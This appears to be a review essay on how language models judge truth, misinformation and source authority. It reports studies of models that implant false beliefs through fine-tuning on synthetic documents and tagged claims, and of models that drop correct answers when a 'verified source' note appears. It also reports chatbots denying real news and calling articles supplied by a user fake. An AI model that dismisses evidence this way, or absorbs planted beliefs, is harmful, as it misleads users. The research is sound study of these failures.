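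That suspicion was partly justified, since the researchers had invented the studies. A model that called a report fabricated was right, even when the claim in the report was true. But the model was asked to summarise the report, and its response would not have told a reader what the report said.

Silent reversals nearly disappeared when Zahraei and colleagues tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation, occurring in only two of 4,592 responses. When asked for a plain summary, the models were still unfaithful to between 37.2% and 45.7% of the posts, mostly because they hedged. The researchers suggest that informal posts state their claims less forcefully than institutional reports do. If so, the high rate of silent reversals applies more to confident, official-sounding documents than to the rumours people usually send to a chatbot.

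### Whether true claims suffer too

Training usually makes models better at telling true claims from false ones. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) gave six families of models political claims that PolitiFact had rated, and measured how much more strongly each model leaned towards "false" on the false claims than on the true ones. In every family, this difference was larger in the finished model than in the pretrained one. For Llama-3.1 70B, it rose from 0.85 in the pretrained model to 1.27 after Meta's training and 1.40 after Tulu-3's. If the models had only become more suspicious, they would have shifted towards "false" on both kinds of claim, and the difference would have stayed about the same. The result does not rule out some extra doubt about true claims, because a model can become more discerning and more suspicious at once.

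*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides a more direct check. Its participants were 2,190 people who believed conspiracy theories. Some discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to talk them out of it, and their belief fell by about 20% on average. A few participants named conspiracies that really happened, such as MKUltra, the CIA's programme of secret drug experiments, and the dialogues did not reduce belief in these.

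This is good evidence that the model was selective, because its instructions were to argue against whatever the person believed. However, the United States government admitted to MKUltra long ago, so a model that simply followed official accounts would not debunk it either. A better test would use a true conspiracy that officials still denied when the model was trained.

Most of the follow-up studies address a different question, which is how people respond to the chatbot. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues also work when people think they are talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed on health topics even though people know they are machines. If a chatbot is wrong about a theory, it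 does more damage when it is persuasive.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people ChatGPT's verdicts on true and false political headlines. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but it also labelled some true ones false, which made people less likely to believe them. Overall, its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The model is now several generations old, so the experiment is better evidence of how a wrong verdict affects people than of how often today's models give one.

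Some models withhold judgement where a debunker would call a claim false. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1, working without outside documents, answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of the claims. An earlier study found that ChatGPT 3.5 withheld a verdict on only 1% to 8% of claims. But Llama refused to write passages in favour of some potentially harmful claims, including some about COVID-19, and readily wrote passages against the same claims. An automated fact-checker that gathers arguments this way would have arguments against such a claim and none for it, even if the claim was true.

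A user's attitude can also change how insistent a model sounds. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) varied how much doubt users expressed about science. When users were openly sceptical, Llama's use of phrases asserting a scientific consensus nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185 on the study's scale, while its hedging barely changed. The other two models in the study responded differently. Llama's reaction is useful if the consensus is right, but a user with a sound objection to a mistaken consensus would meet more insistence than one who had asked politely.

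It may be possible to make a model better at spotting misinformation without making it suspicious of everything. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports that a briefing on misinformation had this effect on a model judging 240 false and 40 true claims about events after its training data ended. The researchers had first asked the model the basis for its judgement of each false claim. It cited general knowledge for 122 and a resemblance to known conspiracy theories for only 9, and it reported having no reliable basis for 108. These self-reports may not reflect how the model reached its verdicts. With only 40 true claims, the study could also miss a modest rise in false alarms.

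### When chatbots deny the news

Early on 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro (Fortune, 2026). That morning, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots why this had happened. It used the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen", and suggested that the user might have been confused by "social media misinformation". Perplexity also denied the capture. Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake.

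*Wired* called such answers expected behaviour, because the training data for the version of ChatGPT it used ended in September 2024. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center disagree. They asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the attack, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they blame the earlier answers on the system that decides when to search.

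ChatGPT had no information about the capture because it did not search, but that does not explain why it denied that the capture had happened. It could have said that its information ended in September 2024. Perplexity did give a date, saying that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", but it also told the user that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation.

Language models often answer as if it were still an earlier year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested this with questions such as which city held the most recent Summer Olympics. Pretrained models gave a real but outdated answer 81% of the time and a current one 4% of the time. After fine-tuning on example answers, they declined to answer 54% of the time and gave a current answer 25% of the time. Fine-tuning made these models more cautious about recent events, which suggests that old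 data does not inevitably lead to confident denial.

The wording of the question may have contributed. Asking why the United States captured Maduro assumes that it did. To a model whose training data ends before the capture, this resembles a question with a false premise, and training on myths teaches models to reject false premises. Truthfulness training could plausibly lead models to deny the capture in this way, but the reports about Maduro do not test this explanation.

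Searching does not help if the model dismisses the results. In *Gaslit by AI*, Mendelson (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot about the indictment of James Comey, a former FBI director. Copilot insisted that Comey was not under indictment, and when Mendelson posted news articles about it, Copilot called them fake. This is one user's account of one conversation, so it does not show how common the behaviour is. But the failure is more serious than ChatGPT's, because Copilot had been given the evidence.

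Chatbots also make the opposite mistake of repeating false claims. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes how a BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts, which ChatGPT and Gemini soon repeated as true. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that one Gemini model correctly said there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London over the city's priorities, then falsely claimed in the same answer that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. A fixed habit of disbelief would not produce these errors. They fit better with systems that state whatever they have retrieved or remembered too confidently, whether or not it supports the user's claim.

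### When a sceptical default is justified

A defender of sceptical models could reply that most claims people send to fact-checkers are false. In FactCheckQA, 88% of the claims with a clear verdict are false. It would be good calibration rather than prejudice for a model that knows nothing else about a claim from such a source to consider it 88% likely to be false.

The reply is sound as long as users ask about the kinds of claims that fact-checkers review. Fact-checkers mostly choose claims that someone already has reason to doubt. Chatbot users also ask about things they have just read in the news, and a much larger share of those are probably true.

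The smallest and largest PaLM-2 models that Bashlovkina and colleagues tested show how much this matters. The smallest was close to a pure sceptic, since it rejected nearly every claim, true or false. If each model went on accepting true claims and rejecting false ones at the same rates, other mixtures of claims would give these results:

| Share of claims that are true | Sceptic's accuracy | Larger model's accuracy | Sceptic's "false" verdicts that are wrong | Larger model's "false" verdicts that are wrong |
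|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, as in FactCheckQA | 85% | 78% | 12% | 3% |
| 20% | 78% | 78% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 51% | 80% | 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 23% | 82% | 80% | 47% |

The sceptic is more accurate only while fewer than about 20% of the claims are true. Even then, its "false" verdicts carry almost no information, because the share of them that is wrong equals the share of claims that are true. A better model's "false" verdicts can also be unreliable. In the last row, where 80% of claims are true, nearly half of the larger model's "false" verdicts are mistakes, although it is right about 82% of claims overall.

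A model may also need different defaults for different claims about the same event. Maduro's capture was real, but many of the photographs of it on social media were fake. EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes how fact-checkers identified some of them by a watermark from Google's image tools. A model that doubted everything about the capture would have correctly doubted those photographs but also wrongly doubted that the capture happened.

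A calibrated sceptic also changes its mind when it sees evidence. Suppose a model starts out thinking that a claim is 12% likely to be true, and then finds a news report of a kind that is 50 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become

(12 / 88) × 50 ≈ 6.8

which is a probability of about 87%. Before the search, the right answer was "probably false, but I haven't checked", and afterwards it is "probably true". A low starting probability never justified a flat "That didn't happen", and it does not justify calling the news report fake.

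## Experiments that train models on truth labels or source reliability

Training a model on truth labels can change how it treats statements the labels don't cover. These changes are useful evidence of what the model learned.

### Truth labels and political statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether training for truthfulness also affects political bias. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning tends to move models to the left. Fine-tuning usually rewards helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so it was unclear which was responsible. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained reward models on truthfulness alone.

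The researchers took open Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and trained them to score correct statements above incorrect ones. They trained each size separately on each of four datasets: TruthfulQA, FEVER, SciQ, and a set of 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini.

The test consisted of 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one on the same topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them, with instructions to keep the statements in each pair similar in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies for clean energy distort the market and waste taxpayers' money.

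Left-leaning statements got a higher average score than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size. These 12 results are not independent, because they all share the same pretraining text and test statements, so a single flaw in the statements could have produced the whole pattern. If the results were independent and each equally likely to lean either way, 11 or more would lean left only about 0.3% of the time.

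Many of the statements are about what a government should do, so they are neither true nor false. A model that had learned only to recognise facts probably wouldn't score one side higher. The left lean therefore suggests that the training taught something besides facts, or brought out something the models had picked up in pretraining. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left, so the result doesn't show that training for truthfulness pushes models left more than training for other goals does.

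### Where the lean might come from

Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other truthfulness datasets, including 35 SciQ examples about climate change. They removed all of it before the training that produced the 11 out of 12 result, so explicit political content explains little of that result.

False statements and right-leaning statements might also share some feature of style, such as more negations. The researchers tested this by training a simple program that uses only runs of up to three words. On the machine-written facts, its political lean resembled that of the reward models, so wording may well explain those results. There was no clear relationship on the other three datasets, so telltale phrases are an unlikely cause there. A larger model could still respond to tone or confidence, which short runs of words capture badly.

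Alternatively, the models may have learned in pretraining to associate accurate text with left-leaning text, perhaps because both are common in the same publications. Rewarding accurate text would then also raise the scores of left-leaning text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide indirect support in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical data. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma versions did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Reducing it substantially took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and three of the four truthfulness datasets are much smaller than that. These results show that associations from pretraining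 can survive reward training, but Christian and colleagues did not measure political lean, so the results do not show that such associations caused this lean.

The models might instead have learned to side with experts, whose views on some disputed topics are closer to those of the left. The results by topic don't fit this explanation well. Fulay and colleagues estimated an overall lean and an adjustment for each topic, and the table shows the sum of the two. A positive number means right-leaning statements scored higher.

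| Topic | Models trained on truth labels | Public models trained on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

The models use different reward scales, so only comparisons within a column mean much. The models trained on truth labels leaned most strongly on labour unions, where the dispute is largely about policy and values, and only mildly on climate change, where scientists largely agree. If truth labels had taught the models to agree with experts, we would expect a strong lean on climate change. That explanation could still be right if most of the climate statements were about policy too.

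The left lean may also come from the test statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them, and it might write more convincing left-leaning statements than right-leaning ones. When Fulay and colleagues had a small model classify the statements, it gave the left-leaning ones an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones an average of only 0.65 of being conservative. A few of the right-leaning statements used language more typical of the left. Repeating the test with sentences from party platforms or speeches would show whether the lean depends on machine-written text.

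### Separating expert endorsement from politics

A better experiment would cross the two factors, so that experts endorse some claims that appeal to the left and some that appeal to the right:

| | Claim that appeals more to the left | Claim that appeals more to the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts endorse it** | Human activity is the main cause of recent global warming | Nuclear power causes fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal |
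| **Experts reject it** | Nuclear power causes more deaths per unit of electricity than coal | Natural processes are the main cause of recent global warming |

A model that had learned facts or expert opinion would score both claims in the top row higher. One that had learned to associate truth with the left would score both claims in the left column higher, including the false one about nuclear power. The experiment would need many claims of each type, surveys to establish which side finds them appealing, and comparison models trained on shuffled labels to show how much of any political lean was present without the truth labels.

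To separate facts from deference as well, the experiment would need a further set of claims on which the experts were wrong.

No direct replication of the study by Fulay and colleagues seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Related work has mostly tested finished chatbots. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) mentions a 2025 study in which larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties, similar to the trend with size in the reward models. It also reports that models still lean left in newer tests, but less than earlier tests suggested.

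*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) treats the number of studies that find a left lean as convincing evidence that the lean exists. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) objects that such studies typically force models to choose between fixed answers, and that this format may produce the lean. If it does, the number of studies adds little evidence. The objection doesn't apply directly to the 2024 result, because reward models score each statement separately.

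### Learning which sources to trust

A model might also learn that some sources deserve more trust than others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with sources that meant nothing to the model beforehand:

1. **Teach the model which source is reliable.** They fine-tuned a Pythia model on questions and answers about famous people, with a random alias in place of each name. Other lines in the data said whom an alias stood for, and each began with one of two random strings, or tags. Lines with the reliable tag matched the answers. For example, a line said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, and the answer to what xyz did was "queen". Lines with the unreliable tag did not match. One said that "abc" was Socrates, but the answers about abc did not fit Socrates.
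2. **Give it new statements from both sources.** They continued training on lines about new aliases, some with each tag, and included no questions.
3. **Test what it absorbed.** They asked about the new aliases. This time the lines with both tags were correct, so a model that absorbed them equally would do equally well on both.

The model answered questions about aliases more accurately when they had been introduced with the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions. The later training contained no questions, so absorbing the lines with the reliable tag more brought no benefit there, and the model had learned to predict both kinds of line equally well. It had carried over the habit of absorbing reliable lines more from the earlier stage. The effect first became noticeable at a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

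One variation resembles a case in which a usually reliable institution is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the tags only 95% reliable, so a few lines tagged as reliable were wrong and a few tagged as unreliable were right. The model absorbed the wrong lines with the reliable tag more than the right lines with the unreliable tag, even though the training data included questions and answers that contradicted the wrong lines.

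The experiment supports the deference explanation, but only for sources with a record of accuracy, since a tag that was right only half the time had no effect. A learner who trusts a health agency because its past statements have held up behaves similarly. However, the only evidence of reliability available in training is whether a source agrees with other text. If hundreds of websites repeat an agency's mistake, the agency's statement predicts what they say, so the agency looks reliable. And if the model recognises a source by its appearance, it could also defer to any text that looks the same, including a forged report or a conspiracy theory written like a journal article.

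The cause of the effect remains uncertain. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found some evidence that, because of the early training, learning from a reliable line also improves answers to related questions, but they call their explanation incomplete. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers how reliable each source is from the rest of its training data. However, on one test the model did better with lines that had a completely new tag than with lines that had the reliable one. All of these results come from artificial data, and the researchers had not reproduced them with the kind of text developers use to train real models.

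### Truthful writers as a group

Ordinary training text has no reliability tags. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that pretraining mixes documents without recording their sources, so models must tell sources apart mainly by style. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed how a model could still learn something like truth from such text. Accurate writers tend to share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, so a model could group them and learn to write as a member of the group. The researchers call the group's shared character a persona.

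On this hypothesis, truthfulness training may only teach the model which persona to adopt, without teaching it any facts. The model would then be matching an endorsed view or imitating a style, depending on what the writers grouped under that persona have in common. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept, so their experiments were not meant to separate truth from expert consensus.

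They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open chatbot, on most of TruthfulQA and tested it on the remaining questions. They also tested it on 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, BIG-bench, after removing any that resembled TruthfulQA. These are the shares of answers that the researchers judged truthful:

| Fine-tuning | Unseen TruthfulQA questions | BIG-bench misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
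| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| General trivia | 15.2% | 45.3% |

The TruthfulQA questions are about unrelated facts, so the gain on unseen questions must come from something more general than the facts in the training answers. Joshi and colleagues attribute it to a truthful persona, but a habit of debunking would produce some of the same gain. On BIG-bench, where the wording and format differ, training on true answers added only about five points, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered scores there much more clearly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can learn a general habit of giving false answers than that it can learn to give true ones in general.

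In their other main experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations written by imaginary agents. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose one at random to count as true. Some agents nearly always used the true meanings, and others nearly always used the false ones. For truthful agents, the model applied the true meaning even to operators that those agents had never used in the training data. When the training data contained no consistently truthful group, the model did not generalize this way and gave false answers even for the most truthful agent.

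The researchers chose the true meanings at random, so only agreement among the agents distinguished them from false ones. The model learned which agents belong together and what their group would say. This is much better evidence that models learn to match an endorsed view than that they learn to track facts, although real facts, unlike these meanings, have consequences that a model can check against other text.

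The small models' internal activity contained both the true and the false answer, whichever agent the equation came from. Joshi and colleagues inferred that fine-tuning may only change which answer a model picks. Later work with a much larger model partly supports this. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The model then gave similarly wrong answers to new questions, but it still assigned higher probabilities to the right answers when the questions were multiple-choice. However, wrong answers of the trained kind had become harder to distinguish from true ones with a truthfulness probe.

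The wrong answers also changed the model's general behaviour, as one would expect if labels act on something like a persona. As the mathematics answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions (roughly, replies that show harmful aims or attitudes) rose from 4% to over 60%. But we can infer little from this about the persona that true answers encourage, which could be a careful investigator or someone who reliably repeats the textbook.

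### Whether official-looking documents implant false beliefs more deeply

Researchers can also deliberately give a model a false belief and test what makes it last. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this with synthetic document fine-tuning. They described a world in which a false claim is true, had a language model write tens of thousands of documents from that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained another model on them. One claim was that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

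The models repeated such claims, used them when writing code for a smart oven, and usually defended them in debate, even after the researchers told them that their training had included something false. They held claims that contradict basic knowledge less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Prior knowledge thus offers some protection against false documents, but mainly where a claim conflicts with much else the model has learned, and many institutional errors are more plausible than such claims.

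To test whether authority matters, Slocum and colleagues had Claude rewrite the documents in four ways. One version cited well-known people and institutions, another cited believable invented ones, and a third cited none. These three worked equally well. The fourth replaced technical language with everyday language, which weakened the belief somewhat on some tests. This may not be an effect of authority, because the rewriting also made the documents more generic, and one of the tests used highly technical wording. Consistency among the documents and clear repetition of the claim mattered much more.

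This result counts against the idea that models defer to impressive names. It can be reconciled with the experiment on tags, because the tags had predicted which statements were right, whereas nothing in this training linked famous institutions to accuracy. The documents also all agreed, so the model never had to choose between sources. A harder test would train a model on equal numbers of official-looking and amateur-looking documents that contradict each other, and check which claims it treats as true. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that models favour institutional sources when the conflicting texts are in the prompt rather than the training data, though repetition can reverse this.

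Institutions may have a different advantage because they usually explain their claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues implanted false versions of 12 recent events in two ways. One used training data from a model told to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. The other used data from a model given a coherent account of a world where the false version was true, including what happened next. The coherent account generally produced deeper belief, and led to less misaligned behaviour for 11 of the 12 events. A mistaken official theory with reasons and consequences may therefore change a model's beliefs, whereas a mistaken label alone would mostly affect its statements.

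This finding also makes bad labels harder to correct. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues observe that any update that contradicts a model's prior knowledge looks like a false fact to the model, whether or not it is true. If a model learned an institution's mistake in pretraining, training it on the correct label alone could leave the old belief in place and have similar side effects. The researchers did not test true updates that contradict a model's prior knowledge, but their results suggest that developers should supply the evidence along with the corrected answer.

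Training can make a model accept nearly any claim from a designated source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model on documents about thousands of different false claims, each preceded by the claim itself inside a special tag. When they put new false claims in the tag and asked simple questions, the original model treated the claims as its own knowledge 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. Readings of the model's internal activity showed little sign that it represented the tagged claims as false.

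This is the clearest case of a model learning to match an endorsed view. However, Sutradhar and Roger trained for that result, so it shows that such learning is possible, not that ordinary truth labels produce it. The model also accepted the tagged claims less firmly than claims implanted one at a time, and abandoned them more easily when users objected. Even so, some of its answers went beyond repeating the tagged claims, inventing authorities to support them and dismissing the true account as outdated.

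## Experiments that change who endorses a claim

Developers do not usually put special tags on the sources they want a model to believe, but ordinary prompts often attribute claims to a government office, a newspaper or a professor. A finished model may respond to these source cues without further training. Researchers measure the response by keeping the claim the same and changing only the attribution. A model that relied only on its own knowledge would give the same answer whoever the prompt named.

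A model can be right to change its answer when the source endorsing a claim changes. As the deference formula implies, a reliable source's word is evidence, and a hearer with little evidence of her own should adjust her view a lot in response. We can therefore conclude little from the size of the shift unless we know what the model could have worked out without the source.

### Claims about people who do not exist

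Schuster and colleagues removed prior knowledge altogether by using 373 invented people, buildings, events and other entities. They made 7,440 conflicts, each a pair of tables that differ in one detail, such as a person's date of birth. They then attributed the tables to invented sources, such as a civil registry, a local newspaper, a private individual or a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505, and asked 13 open models which detail was right. Their measure compares the probability of answer A with and without the attributions:

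source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives one birth date a probability of 55% when the prompt names no sources, and 75% when the prompt credits that date to the registry and the other date to a social media user. Its preference for the registry is then 20 percentage points. The researchers averaged this difference over all the conflicts and showed each pair of tables in both orders, because models often favour whichever comes first.

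Government sources ranked first overall, newspapers second and individuals last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and every model preferred a claim with any source to one with none. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers, while a person's age, sex or academic title made little difference. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models still chose one of the competing claims in most conflicts, although nothing in the prompt could establish which was true.

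Repetition reversed the ranking. The table shows what happened when a government source gave one answer and social media users gave the other:

| How the prompt presented the users' answer | Average change in preference | Which source the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points | Government |
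| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

Naming a second user hardly affected the models' choice, but pasting one user's table twice was enough to make them favor it over the government source. This is nearly the opposite of Goldman's test, under which a second independent witness counts but repetition does not. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, though usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Combining fine-tuning with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition in one small model by up to 79.2%.

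So these models do not simply defer to official sources. An official error that many websites copy benefits from both a respected name and frequent repetition.

### One note from a "verified source"

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the questions with a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is X", where X was wrong. They counted how many previously correct answers changed to X.

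| Model | Wrong answers without a source | Correct answers overturned by the note |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

Gemini resisted such notes almost completely, although the researchers could extract an answer from only about 77% of its replies. The other seven models abandoned 45% to 88% of their correct answers. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a "verified" one the most, so the note's authority affected the answers, not only its presence.

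An endorsement from the user had much less effect on most of the models. When a user claimed to be a domain expert and endorsed the same wrong answer, Grok's error rate rose by 0.8 points, compared with 79.6 points for the verified source. GPT-5.4's error rate fell slightly for the user and rose by 34.5 points for the source. Developers have trained models to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, but Kumar and Chopra conclude that such training can leave a model's deference to bad sources in place.

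They also looked for the cause inside the open models. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Kumar and Chopra averaged the activations for prompts with a wrong source note, subtracted the average for prompts without one, and called the result the source direction. They built a user direction in the same way. To remove a direction v, scaled to length 1, from an activation h, they computed

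h′ = h − (h · v)v

which deletes the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest. In Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction cut agreement with the wrong source by 64 to 78 points. Removing the user direction cut it by at most 11. The reverse separation was less clean, because in OLMo-3.1 removing the source direction reduced agreement with users by 37 points, about as much as removing the user direction did. In OLMo-2, Kumar and Chopra could not tell the effect apart from a change in the model's general assistant persona, and a related direction for authority had no reliable effect in Gemma-4.

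Adding the authority direction to the activations also produced errors on plain questions, which cite no source. In four of the five open families, it turned between 16% and 59% of correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model. These models therefore have an internal signal of endorsement that can change an answer even when the prompt contains no endorsement.

Kumar and Chopra studied finished models and did not compare them before and after truthfulness training, so the experiments do not show where the signal came from. Their main measure starts from correct answers, so it can detect a source making answers worse but not better. They also did not test whether a model without the authority direction still learns from correct sources, which is the main reason to provide sources.

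### Expertise and reputation

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models exam questions in algebra, law and medicine, each followed by a line saying that someone "thinks the answer is" a given option. The person's rank varied, in medicine from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. In one clear example, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost more accuracy when a wrong hint came from someone of higher rank. On one set of medical questions, it was right 54.3% of the time without a hint. A wrong hint lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when it came from a first-year student, 3.3 from a third-year student, 9.3 from a chief resident and 35.6 from a physician. The physician's wrong hints also made the model more confident.

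A correct hint from the physician raised accuracy by 38.1 points. If q is the share of hints that are right, following the physician therefore helps on average when

38.1q > 35.6(1 − q)

or when q is above about 48%. Most physicians would pass that mark on questions from their own exams. For this model, deferring to them is a good policy, and the same habit produces both the gains and the losses.

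Mammen and colleagues were surprised that models changed their answers most readily in mathematics, where answers are the most objective. This may be because they read each model's choice directly from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, so it could not work through the problem first. Without hints, the 11 models got between 18% and 36% of the algebra questions right, which is not far from guessing. A model that is close to guessing has little basis for rejecting an answer endorsed by a professor. The lack of reasoning also makes the experiment a weak test of the claim that reasoning models are as easily misled as others.

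Writing style may affect a model through some of the same mechanisms as an endorser's rank. Mammen and colleagues built an "expertise" direction from correct answers written in the style of a professor or a high-school student, without saying who wrote them. Subtracting this direction made a model perform better when an expert endorsed a wrong answer. A forged report in the right style could therefore gain some of the influence of an expert's endorsement.

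Models also prefer some real institutions to others. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of identical news stories attributed to different outlets and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. They did the same with research papers and online shops. Larger models tended to have stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences ranked the sources similarly.

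The rankings depended on the subject. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but 19% of the time when it was computer vision. They therefore seem to have learned something about which sources are expert in which subjects, rather than just favoring prestige. Other results look less sensible. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the prompt used its name, but in only 53% when the prompt used its X handle. With real articles from a news aggregator, the outlet influenced the models' choices more than the content did, and telling them to ignore the source mostly failed.

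Source preferences may account for some of what looks like political bias. Khan and colleagues say these preferences help explain why models recommend left-leaning news. Peterson's earlier study, *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024), tested how chatbots respond to users' plans and found that a news source's trustworthiness affected the chatbots' praise and criticism more than its ideology did.

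Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, compared such preferences with professional ratings. They showed models screenshots of news articles, changing only the name or logo at the top. One model's ranking of eight outlets, from the *New York Times* down to the *National Enquirer*, had a correlation of 0.88 with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades outlets for accuracy. The outlet counted about 1.8 times as much as signs of good or bad sourcing in the article. Liao and Cao worry about this, but they had asked whether the screenshot showed a "credible, trustworthy news source", and the outlet's name is the most relevant evidence for that question. They accept that most of the preference is warranted. Some of it isn't, since the model rated the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror* and the site rates the *Mirror* higher.

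### What a truth probe reads

A model may repeat a source's answer while its activations still distinguish that answer from the right one. Researchers look for this with a truth probe. They run many statements labelled true or false through a model, copy the activations at the end of each statement, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from those activations. The simplest probe is a weighted sum, and its weights define a "truth direction". If the probe also works on subjects it was not trained on, the activations must contain information that correlates with truth.

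Many other properties also correlate with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used Meta's LLaMA 30B to train probes on plain statements about cities, animals, companies and other subjects. The probes were right about 82% of the time on scientific facts, which were not in their training data. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37% to 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to between 53% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned something that matched truth only in simple positive sentences.

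Better training data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann see a deeper one. A probe is trained to predict labels, and researchers can confidently label only statements that nobody seriously disputes. Such statements also appear in textbooks, are widely believed and are accepted by scientists. A probe that detected "accepted by the scientific community" would therefore predict the labels as well as one that detected truth. If some labels were wrong, a probe for "found in many textbooks" might even predict them better than a probe for truth. Truth and endorsement are linked in the same way when the model itself is trained, and probing its internals does not separate them.

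Levinstein and Herrmann add that an accurate probe may not show what the model believes. They imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are the opposite of what he believes. Information counts as a model's belief only if the model itself uses it. Kumar and Chopra's method partly meets this requirement, because changing the activations changed the model's answers.

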